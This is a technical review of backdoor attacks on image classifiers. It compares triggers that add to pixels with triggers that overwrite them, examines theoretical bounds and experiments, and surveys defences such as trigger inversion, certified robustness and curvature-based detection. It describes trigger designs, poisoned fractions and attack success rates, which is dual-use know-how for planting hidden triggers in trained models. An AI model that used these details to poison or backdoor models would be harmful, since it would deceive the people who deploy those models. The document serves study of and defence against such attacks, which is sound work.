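The weights in the one-pixel example are similar because overwriting erases the pixel's variation in only 5% of the training data. At test time it erases that variation in every attacked image, so the success rates can differ much more. The table shows the share of triggered images that get a positive score when the trigger raises the pixel by 0.2 on average in both training and testing. It assumes 5% poison and Gaussian pixel values, and ignores clipping.

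| Pixels the model uses | Added trigger | Overwritten pixel |
|---|---|---|
| The triggered pixel alone | 79% | 100% |
| The triggered pixel and a neighbour with correlation 0.9 | 97% | 83% |

A one-pixel added trigger fails on images where that pixel was originally more than 0.2 below average. Overwriting sets the pixel to the same positive value in every image, so an overwriting trigger never fails.

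With two pixels, the model learns to subtract most of the neighbour's brightness from the triggered pixel. In clean images and images with an added trigger, this cancels most of the triggered pixel's natural variation, which makes the trigger easier to detect. In an overwritten image, the triggered pixel has no natural variation to cancel, so subtracting the neighbour's brightness only adds noise.

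Two triggers with the same average effect can therefore have quite different success rates, and either form can have the higher rate. A real network takes thousands of pixels as input and isn't limited to a weighted sum, so these percentages don't predict how it would behave.

### Which conclusions survive?

The idea that separation from clean data helps the attacker still holds for overwritten pixels, but the L2 norm becomes a worse measure of that separation. Wang and colleagues' bounds come from shifting the clean density by η and calculating how much the shifted and original densities overlap. Overwriting instead puts every triggered image on a flat slice of the input space, where the covered pixels exactly match the pattern. If pixel values varied continuously, a clean image would land on that slice with probability zero, so clean and triggered data would not overlap, whatever colour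 the patch was.

By this argument, even a patch of the average grey could succeed with enough data and a flexible enough model. This contradicts one part of the additive theorem, that triggers below a certain size fail. But a linear model would learn nothing from the grey patch, because the weight in the one-pixel example is zero when c is zero.

Real pixels have only 256 levels, and a network trained on limited data can't separate nearly identical images. How well a patch works as a trigger therefore depends on how often clean images already contain something close to it. A plain white square resembles the corner of any photograph with a white background, but a black-and-white checkerboard is rare.

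A threshold for patches would also need a new argument about learning speed. The additive theorem assumes that a model learns poisoned data about as fast as clean data. But with an overwritten patch, the correct output can jump to the attacker's label exactly at the slice. Wang and colleagues' formula, in which the squared trigger length grows with ln n, therefore doesn't apply to patches on varied backgrounds.

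The rule about low-variance directions doesn't transfer directly either. An attacker who adds a trigger can choose any direction, including one that changes the whole image slightly. An attacker who uses an opaque patch chooses its location and pattern, but the direction of the change also depends on the pixels the patch covers. The two-pixel example also shows that overwriting can add noise along a direction that had little variance in clean data.

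Pixel limits affect both forms of trigger, but they are a particular problem for proofs that let the trigger's strength, α, grow without bound. For convex losses, a broad family that includes squared error, Flynn and colleagues prove that a best training strength exists by showing that the model's weight along the trigger starts at zero, becomes positive and returns towards zero as α goes to infinity. If α is capped at 1.9, the weight may still be rising at that point. Peinemann and colleagues' one-example attack has a similar problem because it multiplies the trigger at test time, and an opaque patch can't get brighter than white.

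The linear results look easier to adapt to overwriting. Granziol and Flynn write the poisoned data matrix as the clean matrix plus a rank-one term, which adds the same pattern to every poisoned example. Overwriting twelve values changes only twelve rows of that matrix, so the change has a rank of at most twelve. The change also depends on the clean data, so their limits need recalculating, but the same algebra should still help.

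With plenty of data, independent pixels of variance 1 and almost no regularisation, the average output for a patch with contrast norm c is φc²/(1 − φ + φc²). The corrected formula for addition is φα²/(1 + φα²). The two formulas are nearly the same when φ is small, so a patch with ten times the contrast still needs only about a hundredth of the poisoned fraction for the same average output. Flynn and colleagues' more general model is based on a theorem by Loureiro and colleagues about mixtures of Gaussian clouds. The theorem lets each cloud have its own covariance matrix, so it is a natural starting point for a theory of patches.

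### Which form did the experiments use?

Four papers that analyse added triggers also report experiments on images, but only one clearly tests the form it analyses on photographs.

| Paper | Theory | Image experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | added | overwritten squares, plus patch, blended and warping attacks |
| Flynn and colleagues | added | added 2×2 corner patch |
| Granziol and Flynn | added | small crosses and squares, form not stated |
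| Mu and colleagues | added | several forms, including blending and warping |

Wang and colleagues don't specify how they applied the BadNets square in the first version of their paper, from 2023. The 2024 conference version describes "replacing the original pixels with identical values", which is overwriting. A caption in the same paper describes a BadNets square as "added" to a traffic sign, but "added" seems to have its everyday meaning there.

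On MNIST this makes no difference, because the corner is black. The test that varied the poisoned fraction also used MNIST, with a 2×2 square of brightness 5 out of 255, so it is fair evidence for the additive theory. Clean accuracy stayed at 98% when half the data carried the trigger and fell to 42% when 99% did.

On CIFAR-10 it matters a lot because the brighter squares change the image slightly less. If the covered pixels average 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the typical L2 norm of the change falls from about 2.7 at brightness 1 to 2.2 at brightness 30. Over the same range, the attack's success rate rose from 51% to 99%. A nearly black square may have done worse because dark corners are common in photographs.

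The results would fit the theory better if the software had added the values, because the norm would then rise from 0.02 to 0.61. But 51% success from a change of one brightness level would be very surprising. Lin and colleagues poisoned the same fraction of CIFAR-10 and got only 13% with a white square at an opacity of 0.2, a far larger change.

Wang and colleagues compare BadNets with WaNet, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend. None of these four triggers adds a fixed vector. They also plot the variance of each coordinate in the triggered data. If the coordinates are pixels, those under the BadNets square have zero variance, so BadNets should appear to change the lowest-variance coordinates. But the paper reports that the other three attacks change low-variance coordinates more. The coordinates may instead be features inside the network, which the theory allows as inputs, but the description doesn't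 specify this.

Their tests on generative models are further from the additive form. In the image generator, the trigger is a new class label, and the square patch appears in the output. In the translation model, the trigger is the inserted word "Brunson", which produced the attacker's chosen word more than 96% of the time. These tests show that backdoors work in generative models, but they don't measure the effect of adding a vector.

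On CIFAR-10, Flynn and colleagues test an added trigger, a 2×2 corner patch that raises all twelve colour values by the same amount. They vary its norm in training from 0 to 1.5 and keep it at 0.5 in testing. At a norm of 1.5, each value rises by 0.43, so any value above 0.57 would exceed 1, the maximum for an ordinary image file. The poisoned images are all aeroplanes, which often have bright sky in the corners, and the detailed description of the experiment doesn't mention clipping, so some of the triggered inputs probably couldn't exist as ordinary image files. The experiment is a good test of a theory about added triggers, but its patch adds to the pixels and doesn't overwrite them as a sticker would.

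Granziol and Flynn describe a change of fixed size α as "equivalent to whiting/blacking out certain pixels". This is true only if those pixels all start at the same value. In one experiment they placed a 2×2 cross in the corner of MNIST digits, where adding and overwriting give the same result, and the attack succeeded 79.8% of the time. They also tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, where the results differ, but don't specify whether the trigger added to the pixels or overwrote them.

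Their CIFAR-10 results also show that training settings can greatly affect whether the attack succeeds. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the success rate was 2.4% at a learning rate (the step size in training) of 0.01 and 77.2% at 0.03. A modest difference between theory and experiment could therefore come from the training method as easily as from the form of the trigger.

Mu and colleagues state that they assume addition to simplify their analysis. In their experiments, a backdoored model gave the attacker's label to at least 40% of the adversarial examples made for it, including with blended, reflected and warped triggers. The theorem may explain part of this result, but it can't explain why the result holds for triggers that add no fixed vector.

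### The case for additive models

Additive triggers are much easier to analyze. Flynn and colleagues can describe the poisoned data with one covariance matrix, the class average, the trigger vector and the poisoned fraction, and then calculate how the model responds to each. A full theory of patches would also need the distribution of the pixels the patch covers, which changes with its location.

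For small patches and low poisoned fractions, treating an overwritten patch as an added one may also matter little during training. Overwriting a 3×3 patch in 1% of CIFAR-10 images leaves more than 99% of the pixels in each poisoned image intact, and the other 99% of images are unchanged. When a high-contrast patch covers a fairly uniform background, most of the change it makes is the same in every poisoned image.

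Deep networks also show the trends that additive models predict, even for triggers those models don't cover. Lin and colleagues found that as the trigger used in training gets stronger, attack success rises and then falls, not only for sine waves, which are added, but also for blended squares and warps. Clean accuracy also tended to be higher with stronger training triggers. The general mechanism therefore probably doesn't depend on addition.

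However, trends are weak evidence for exact formulas, because many theories would predict that a very faint trigger fails and a clearer one works. An experiment would support an additive formula for patches only if its results matched the threshold or peak that the formula predicts on varying backgrounds.

### Direct comparisons

Some papers test more than one form, but they don't isolate the effect of form. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) studies attacks with several target labels, where the model has to recognise the original class to choose the right target. On CIFAR-10, with five target classes and 0.1% of the data poisoned, triggers that replaced pixels succeeded about 90% of the time, while blended triggers stayed below 80%. The paper attributes this to the blended pattern covering the whole image and interfering with the features the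 model needs to recognise the class. This explanation depends on the trigger's area as much as its form, and blending isn't the same as adding a fixed vector.

*DETOUR* (2026), an attack on object detectors, adds a pattern inside a mask because replacing the pixels would be easier to see. That reason is not evidence about which form gives the stronger attack.

*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* gives added and overwriting triggers separate formulas and tests both, but at different sizes. On a CIFAR-10 image, an added trigger that changes values by 3/255 has an L2 norm of at most 0.65, while a white 3×3 patch has a typical norm of about 3.1 if the pixels it covers average 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Such mismatches are common because, as Gao and colleagues note, attackers usually limit a patch by its area but an added trigger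 by its largest pixel change.

*CEPA* (2024), a method for reconstructing triggers, represents a BadNets patch as an addition that can differ for each image. The reconstructed patch appeared in the right place but didn't look the same as the real one. An image-dependent addition can therefore locate an overwritten patch in practice, but this result doesn't justify using one fixed vector for all images.

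Turner and colleagues' adjustable pattern comes closest to linking the two forms, since it is nearly a pure addition at low amplitudes and becomes an opaque patch at full amplitude. But raising the amplitude also makes the trigger larger. A cleaner test, which none of these papers runs, would be to overwrite a patch with a pattern p in one set of images and add p − μ to the same pixels in another, where μ is their average clean value. Without clipping, both triggers would shift the average image equally, but only the overwriting one would erase the original pixel values.

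## Which defences depend on the form of the trigger?

A defender rarely knows which trigger to look for, so most defences assume something about it. For example, the variance test of Aseervatham and colleagues works only if the trigger replaces or blends pixels. Other defences assume a limit on the trigger's size but allow any form, or look for the mark that a backdoor leaves in the model.

### Searching for the trigger

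Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from a trained model. The defender has the model and some clean images, but not the poisoned training data. For each label, an optimiser searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to most of the clean images. If one label needs a far smaller change than the others, it is probably the attacker's target.

Most inversion methods build on Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, according to Tao, Shen and colleagues, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022). Neural Cleanse looks for a mask m and a pattern p that minimise

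loss[ f((1 − m)⊙x + m⊙p), t ] + c·‖m‖₁,

where t is the label under test, ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, and c sets how much size counts. The first term rewards a trigger that works, and the second rewards a small one.

This is the overwriting formula, except that the mask can take values between 0 and 1. The search therefore covers blended patterns as well as opaque patches, but it can only approximate an added trigger. The size penalty also makes the search less likely to find faint triggers that cover the whole image. Brightening a mid-grey pixel by 8/255 with a white pattern takes a mask value of about 0.063. Over the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, these values add up to 64, compared with 9 for an opaque 3×3 patch, even though the brightening has the smaller L2 norm.

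Tao and colleagues dropped the mask and let the optimiser change each pixel value directly:

T(x) = clip(x + b⁺ − b⁻),

where b⁺ brightens and b⁻ darkens, each by anything from zero to the full range. The size penalty roughly counts the changed pixels. The two variables are separate because most pixels should stay unchanged, and each variable follows a curve that flattens out near zero, where the optimiser can settle. A single variable running from full darkening to full brightening would pass through zero at its steepest point.

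This formula describes an added trigger with clipping, so at full strength it can also produce an opaque patch, like Turner and colleagues' pattern.

In a test on an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 network, both methods searched for a change that turned aeroplanes into dogs. Neural Cleanse, which uses the overwriting formula, spread its trigger over 725 pixels, changed most of them only slightly, and succeeded 66% of the time. The method of Tao and colleagues, which uses the additive formula, concentrated its trigger in 39 pixels and succeeded 83% of the time. The size penalty and the quality of the optimiser seem to matter more here than whether the formula adds or overwrites.

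The test also shows that a network without a backdoor can have small working triggers, so scanners compare trigger sizes across labels. Changing 822 pixels was enough to make an ordinary ImageNet network classify 70% of loggerhead turtle images as kangaroos.

### Detection by trigger type

Neither formula describes a warp, but the additive search still detected WaNet. Tao and colleagues scanned four published WaNet models and calculated an anomaly index, which is high when one label's trigger is unusually small. An index above 2 counts as a detection.

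| Training data of the WaNet model | Neural Cleanse | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.51 | 3.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.74 | 2.25 |
| German traffic signs | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| CelebA | 1.03 | 3.04 |

Tao and colleagues explain that the models had learned to respond to simple features such as curly lines, which a few pixels can imitate. A search can therefore expose a backdoor without reproducing the attacker's trigger, as long as some other small change also activates it. There was less room for improvement with patch-like polygon triggers. K-Arm, a scanner based on Neural Cleanse, already had an accuracy near 90% on 300 models, and replacing its optimiser raised this by about two percentage points.

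Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, made the form of the trigger part of the search. They write a triggered image as

T(x) = φ⁻¹((1 − m)⊙φ(x) + m⊙p).

The function φ converts the image to another representation, the trigger overwrites or blends part of that representation, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back into pixels. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. Two neural networks, trained during the search, approximate φ and φ⁻¹.

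Added triggers also fit this formula, given the right φ. If φ(x) = e^(−x), adding a positive amount η to a pixel multiplies φ(x) by e^(−η). This is the same as blending φ(x) with zero at an opacity of 1 − e^(−η).

A search this flexible can also find changes unrelated to the planted backdoor. *UNICORN* therefore adds a test of the network's internal responses. It combines the responses most affected by the trigger with the remaining responses to a different image, and requires the mixture to produce the target label. Without this requirement, the recovered triggers' average success rate on one CIFAR-10 network fell from 94% to 65%.

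The next table shows how often the recovered triggers worked on new images, for backdoors in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. These are not detection rates, but a search that can't find a working trigger gives a defence little evidence of a backdoor.

| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | *UNICORN* |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| Blended pattern | 90.8% | 99.7% |
| Added sine wave | 89.7% | 99.2% |
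| Photo filters (three) | 63.6% to 73.9% | 94.6% to 97.5% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 61.9% | 99.95% |
| Colour rounding (BppAttack) | 55.8% | 99.3% |

Neural Cleanse did almost as well on the added sine wave as on the patch, which overwrites pixels, although its formula can't represent the sine wave exactly. Its results dropped only for filters, warps and colour rounding, where the change at each pixel depends on the image in a more complicated way.

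*UNICORN* still assumes a small trigger. By default, the mask may cover at most 10% of the transformed input, and the triggered image must have an SSIM score above 0.85.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, review the results of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran competitions in backdoor detection. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in those competitions. They measure detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. In the first four image-classification rounds (2020 and 2021), Purdue University's inversion methods scored between 0.90 and 0.92, while Indiana University's scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in the three rounds listed for it. Each figure covers a whole round, so it doesn't show which types of trigger a team missed.

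Reese and colleagues say that a main limitation of inversion is its assumption that the trigger is consistent and small. "Small" here means small in the network's internal features, so a method that searches those features can allow a large change in pixels. FeatureRE, one of the programme's methods, searches them using the observation that triggered images share a fixed pattern of internal responses, separate from the responses to ordinary content. It detected backdoored models with 93% accuracy in tests that included both BadNets and WaNet.

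Other methods narrow the search to patches. TopoTrigger favours triggers made of few connected pieces, and ODSCAN searches for patches in object detectors, which are models that locate objects in a scene. It is reasonable to assume that an object detector's trigger is a patch, because most are. Purdue's methods scored 0.96 and 0.93 in the two object-detection rounds.

Some defences check each incoming image instead of the model. Zhou and colleagues find the small region that most influences the prediction and paste it onto clean images. If the model then labels those images differently, the region probably contains a trigger. An earlier filter, STRIP, blends the whole suspect image with clean ones, which can weaken the trigger. Pasting keeps a patch intact, but it isn't suited to a faint pattern spread across the image, because the region would hold only a fragment of the pattern.

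### Guarantees that limit the trigger's size

A certificate is a proof that no trigger within a stated limit can change a model's prediction. To produce one, the defender needs to know only that limit, whereas in the adversarial training that Manoj and Blum analysed, the learner must know the whole family of possible triggers.

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, obtained a certificate by training many models, each on a copy of the training set with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel value. The models then vote. A small change to the training images disappears in the noise, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes. Suppose the winning label gets at least a share p_A and the runner-up at most p_B. The training triggers then can't have changed the result if

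√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here δᵢ is the change to the i-th of r poisoned images, measured by its L2 norm. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

The certificate limits only the total squared change, and the changes can all be different, so it covers overwritten patches and warps as well as added triggers. In Granziol and Flynn's linear model, the attack's average effect depends on the same total for a dataset of a given size.

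Opaque patches are too large for the certificate in practice. With p_A = 90%, p_B = 10% and σ = 1 (noise as strong as the whole range from black to white), the right-hand side is 1.28. A white 3×3 patch on mid-grey has a norm of 2.60, so the certificate doesn't cover even one poisoned image. The table uses 2.90, the patch's typical norm on CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Poisoned images | Largest certified norm per image, σ = 1 | Noise σ needed to cover the patch |
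|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 23 |
| 500 | 0.057 | 51 |

With 500 poisoned images, which is 1% of CIFAR-10, the certificate allows each value under the patch to change by about 3 brightness levels out of 255. Noise strong enough to cover an opaque patch would leave nothing of the photographs to learn from. (The last column is also optimistic, because it assumes that the vote would still be 90% to 10% after so much noise.)

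Some very faint triggers fall inside the limit. A 2×2 square of brightness 5 in the black corner of an MNIST digit has a norm of 0.039. With the same vote and noise, the certificate covers this trigger in up to about 1,070 training images.

The guarantee is only that two votes on the same test image will agree, one by models trained with the triggers and one by models trained without them. Both training sets contain the attacker's false labels, and Weber and colleagues note that the system can still be vulnerable to attacks that only flip labels. The proof also doesn't limit the trigger in the test image, so if that trigger hides what the true label depends on, the two votes can agree and both be wrong.

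The type of noise affects which triggers are easiest to certify against. With uniform noise, the condition depends approximately on the sum of the absolute changes instead of the L2 norm. For one poisoned image and the same 90% to 10% vote, certifying against a white 3×3 patch on mid-grey requires uniform noise with a range of 27, while brightening every value by 8/255 requires a range of 189. With Gaussian noise, the patch is the harder of the two, requiring a σ of 2.0 compared with 1.4 for the brightening. Weber and colleagues used Gaussian noise in their experiments because it certifies against larger triggers.

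An L0 certificate covers changes of any size to a limited number of values. A certificate for any 27 values would cover every 3×3 patch in an RGB image, whatever its colours, but almost no trigger that spreads over the whole image.

### Certificates for training and test triggers together

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) limits the attacker in both training and testing. In one version, the defender divides the training set into N parts and trains a separate model on each. An attacker who adds or removes R images can affect at most R of the models, whatever those images look like. To protect against test-time changes of limited L2 norm, the defender adds Gaussian noise to the image before the models vote.

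The training trigger can therefore have any form and any size, but the test trigger must be small. For two labels and a winning share p, the paper's formula gives this limit on the test trigger's norm:

σ·{ Φ⁻¹[(p − R/N)/(1 − R/N)] − Φ⁻¹[1/(2(1 − R/N))] }.

With 100 models and a 90% vote, the limit is 1.28σ if the attacker changes no training images, 1.08σ for 10 images and 0.50σ for 30. It reaches zero at 40 images, because the attacker could then control enough votes to cause a tie. A typical attack on CIFAR-10 poisons 500 images, far more than 40. Even with 10 poisoned images, the guarantee would cover a white 3×3 patch on mid-grey only if σ were above 2.4.

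The paper also certifies MNIST models against bounded changes to a number of training images, combined with a change to the test image of norm up to 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the single white pixel in the *BadNets* experiments has a norm of 1, which is five times that limit.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* gets these combined guarantees from differential privacy, which limits how much a random procedure's output can reveal about any one input. If any single training example has little effect on the trained model, a few poisoned examples also have little effect. Researchers can therefore reuse existing privacy calculations for each step and combine them numerically, although certifying one of the training methods still requires training many models.

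*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies the same approach to language models. It adds randomness to the model's parameters and to the test text, and its guarantee also applies only to changes within a certified radius.

### Looking for a spike in curvature

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) studies a sign of a backdoor that can be found without a formula for the trigger. The loss of a backdoored model can change sharply when part of the trigger appears. The input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, measures how sharply the loss curves, and its top eigenvector is the direction of greatest curvature. If that eigenvector, viewed as an image, looks like a small square or an L, the model may have a backdoor.

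The theory uses kernel regression, which predicts an output by adding up the influence of training examples according to their similarity to the input. Suppose m poisoned examples lie close together, and a triggered test input lies at a distance r from them. With a Gaussian similarity function of width ℓ, the trigger shifts the output by

Δf = e^(−r²/(2ℓ²)) · m/(c + m),

where c grows with the size of the dataset and the penalty on complicated models. The resulting spike in curvature is

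spike = (r²/ℓ⁴)·(Δf)².

While m is small, doubling the number of poisoned examples doubles the shift and quadruples the spike. A weak attack can therefore start to work before its spike stands out from the model's normal curvature.

The spike also depends on r. The table is for ℓ = 1 and many poisoned examples, so m/(c + m) is close to 1.

| Distance r | Shift in output | Spike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
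| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |

As the test input approaches the poisoned examples, the attack gets stronger and the spike vanishes, because the output there is high but nearly flat. Granziol calls this the near-clone regime and concludes that methods that look for the spike can't detect such an attack. The formula leaves out a second part of the Hessian, which doesn't vanish there unless the prediction is exactly right. But that part is the same in every direction, so it wouldn't reveal the trigger either. In a linear model, the output never flattens out, so the near-clone regime doesn't exist.

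These formulas don't depend on whether the trigger adds to the image or overwrites pixels. They assume that the model treats all poisoned examples as nearly identical, though two photographs with the same trigger can be very different. Granziol argues that such photographs become similar inside the network. In a CIFAR-10 network with φ = 1%, the average internal features of the nine non-target classes were 5.1 to 6.2 units from the target class's average on clean images. With the trigger, they were 1.1 to 1.8 units away. This supports the assumption, but the spike in a deep network also depends on how strongly its features respond to each pixel, which these distances don't measure.

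The main experiments used an L-shaped added trigger and a 110-layer residual network. As the poisoned fraction increased, the attack began to succeed before the top eigenvector began to resemble the trigger, as the theory predicts. The eigenvector showed a noisy L in the trigger's exact position when the network was trained without random cropping and flipping, but the L could appear elsewhere in the image when these were used.

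### Penalising steep slopes

Granziol also tests a defence that adds a penalty to training, equal to κ/2 times the squared slope of the loss with respect to the input. The penalty makes the model less sensitive to small changes in an image, but also less able to fit its training data, so accuracy falls. In a linear model, it amounts to the ordinary penalty on large weights.

The results below are for φ = 2%, with random cropping and flipping. They are evidently for CIFAR-10, judging by the accuracies.

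| Penalty κ | Accuracy, 90 passes | Attack success, 90 passes | Accuracy, 450 passes | Attack success, 450 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

After 90 passes through the data, raising the penalty tenfold cut attack success from 82.10% to 6.63% and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. Training for 450 passes restored most of that accuracy but raised attack success to 70.68%. The strongest penalty may therefore have worked partly by slowing learning, so that the network hadn't yet learned the trigger after 90 passes.

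Granziol says that longer training improves the trade-off between accuracy and safety, but the gain is small. With the strongest penalty, 450 passes over the training data gave almost the same accuracy and attack success as 90 passes with the middle penalty. Elsewhere in the table, longer training raised accuracy by about 1.4 points at an attack success of 82%. In the conclusion, Granziol describes some of the networks as immune to data poisoning. That claim is too strong, because training for five times as long brings the backdoor back.

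Limiting the slope of the model's output should weaken faint triggers most. If the output rises at a steady rate along the trigger, the total rise equals the slope times the trigger's norm. A white 3×3 patch on mid-grey has a norm of 2.60, while Gao and colleagues' sparse, faint trigger has a norm of at most 0.54. The patch therefore needs at most about a fifth of the slope to produce the same rise. Granziol's experiments don't test this prediction because they don't compare triggers of different norms.

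The experiments do include a WaNet warp. Stronger penalties again reduced attack success more than accuracy. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the top eigenvector already showed a grid, possibly because WaNet builds its warp from a grid of control points. The grid disappeared once the penalty made the attack ineffective. Granziol remarks that the warp was harder to see than the L but easier to detect from the curvature, and calls the observation anecdotal.
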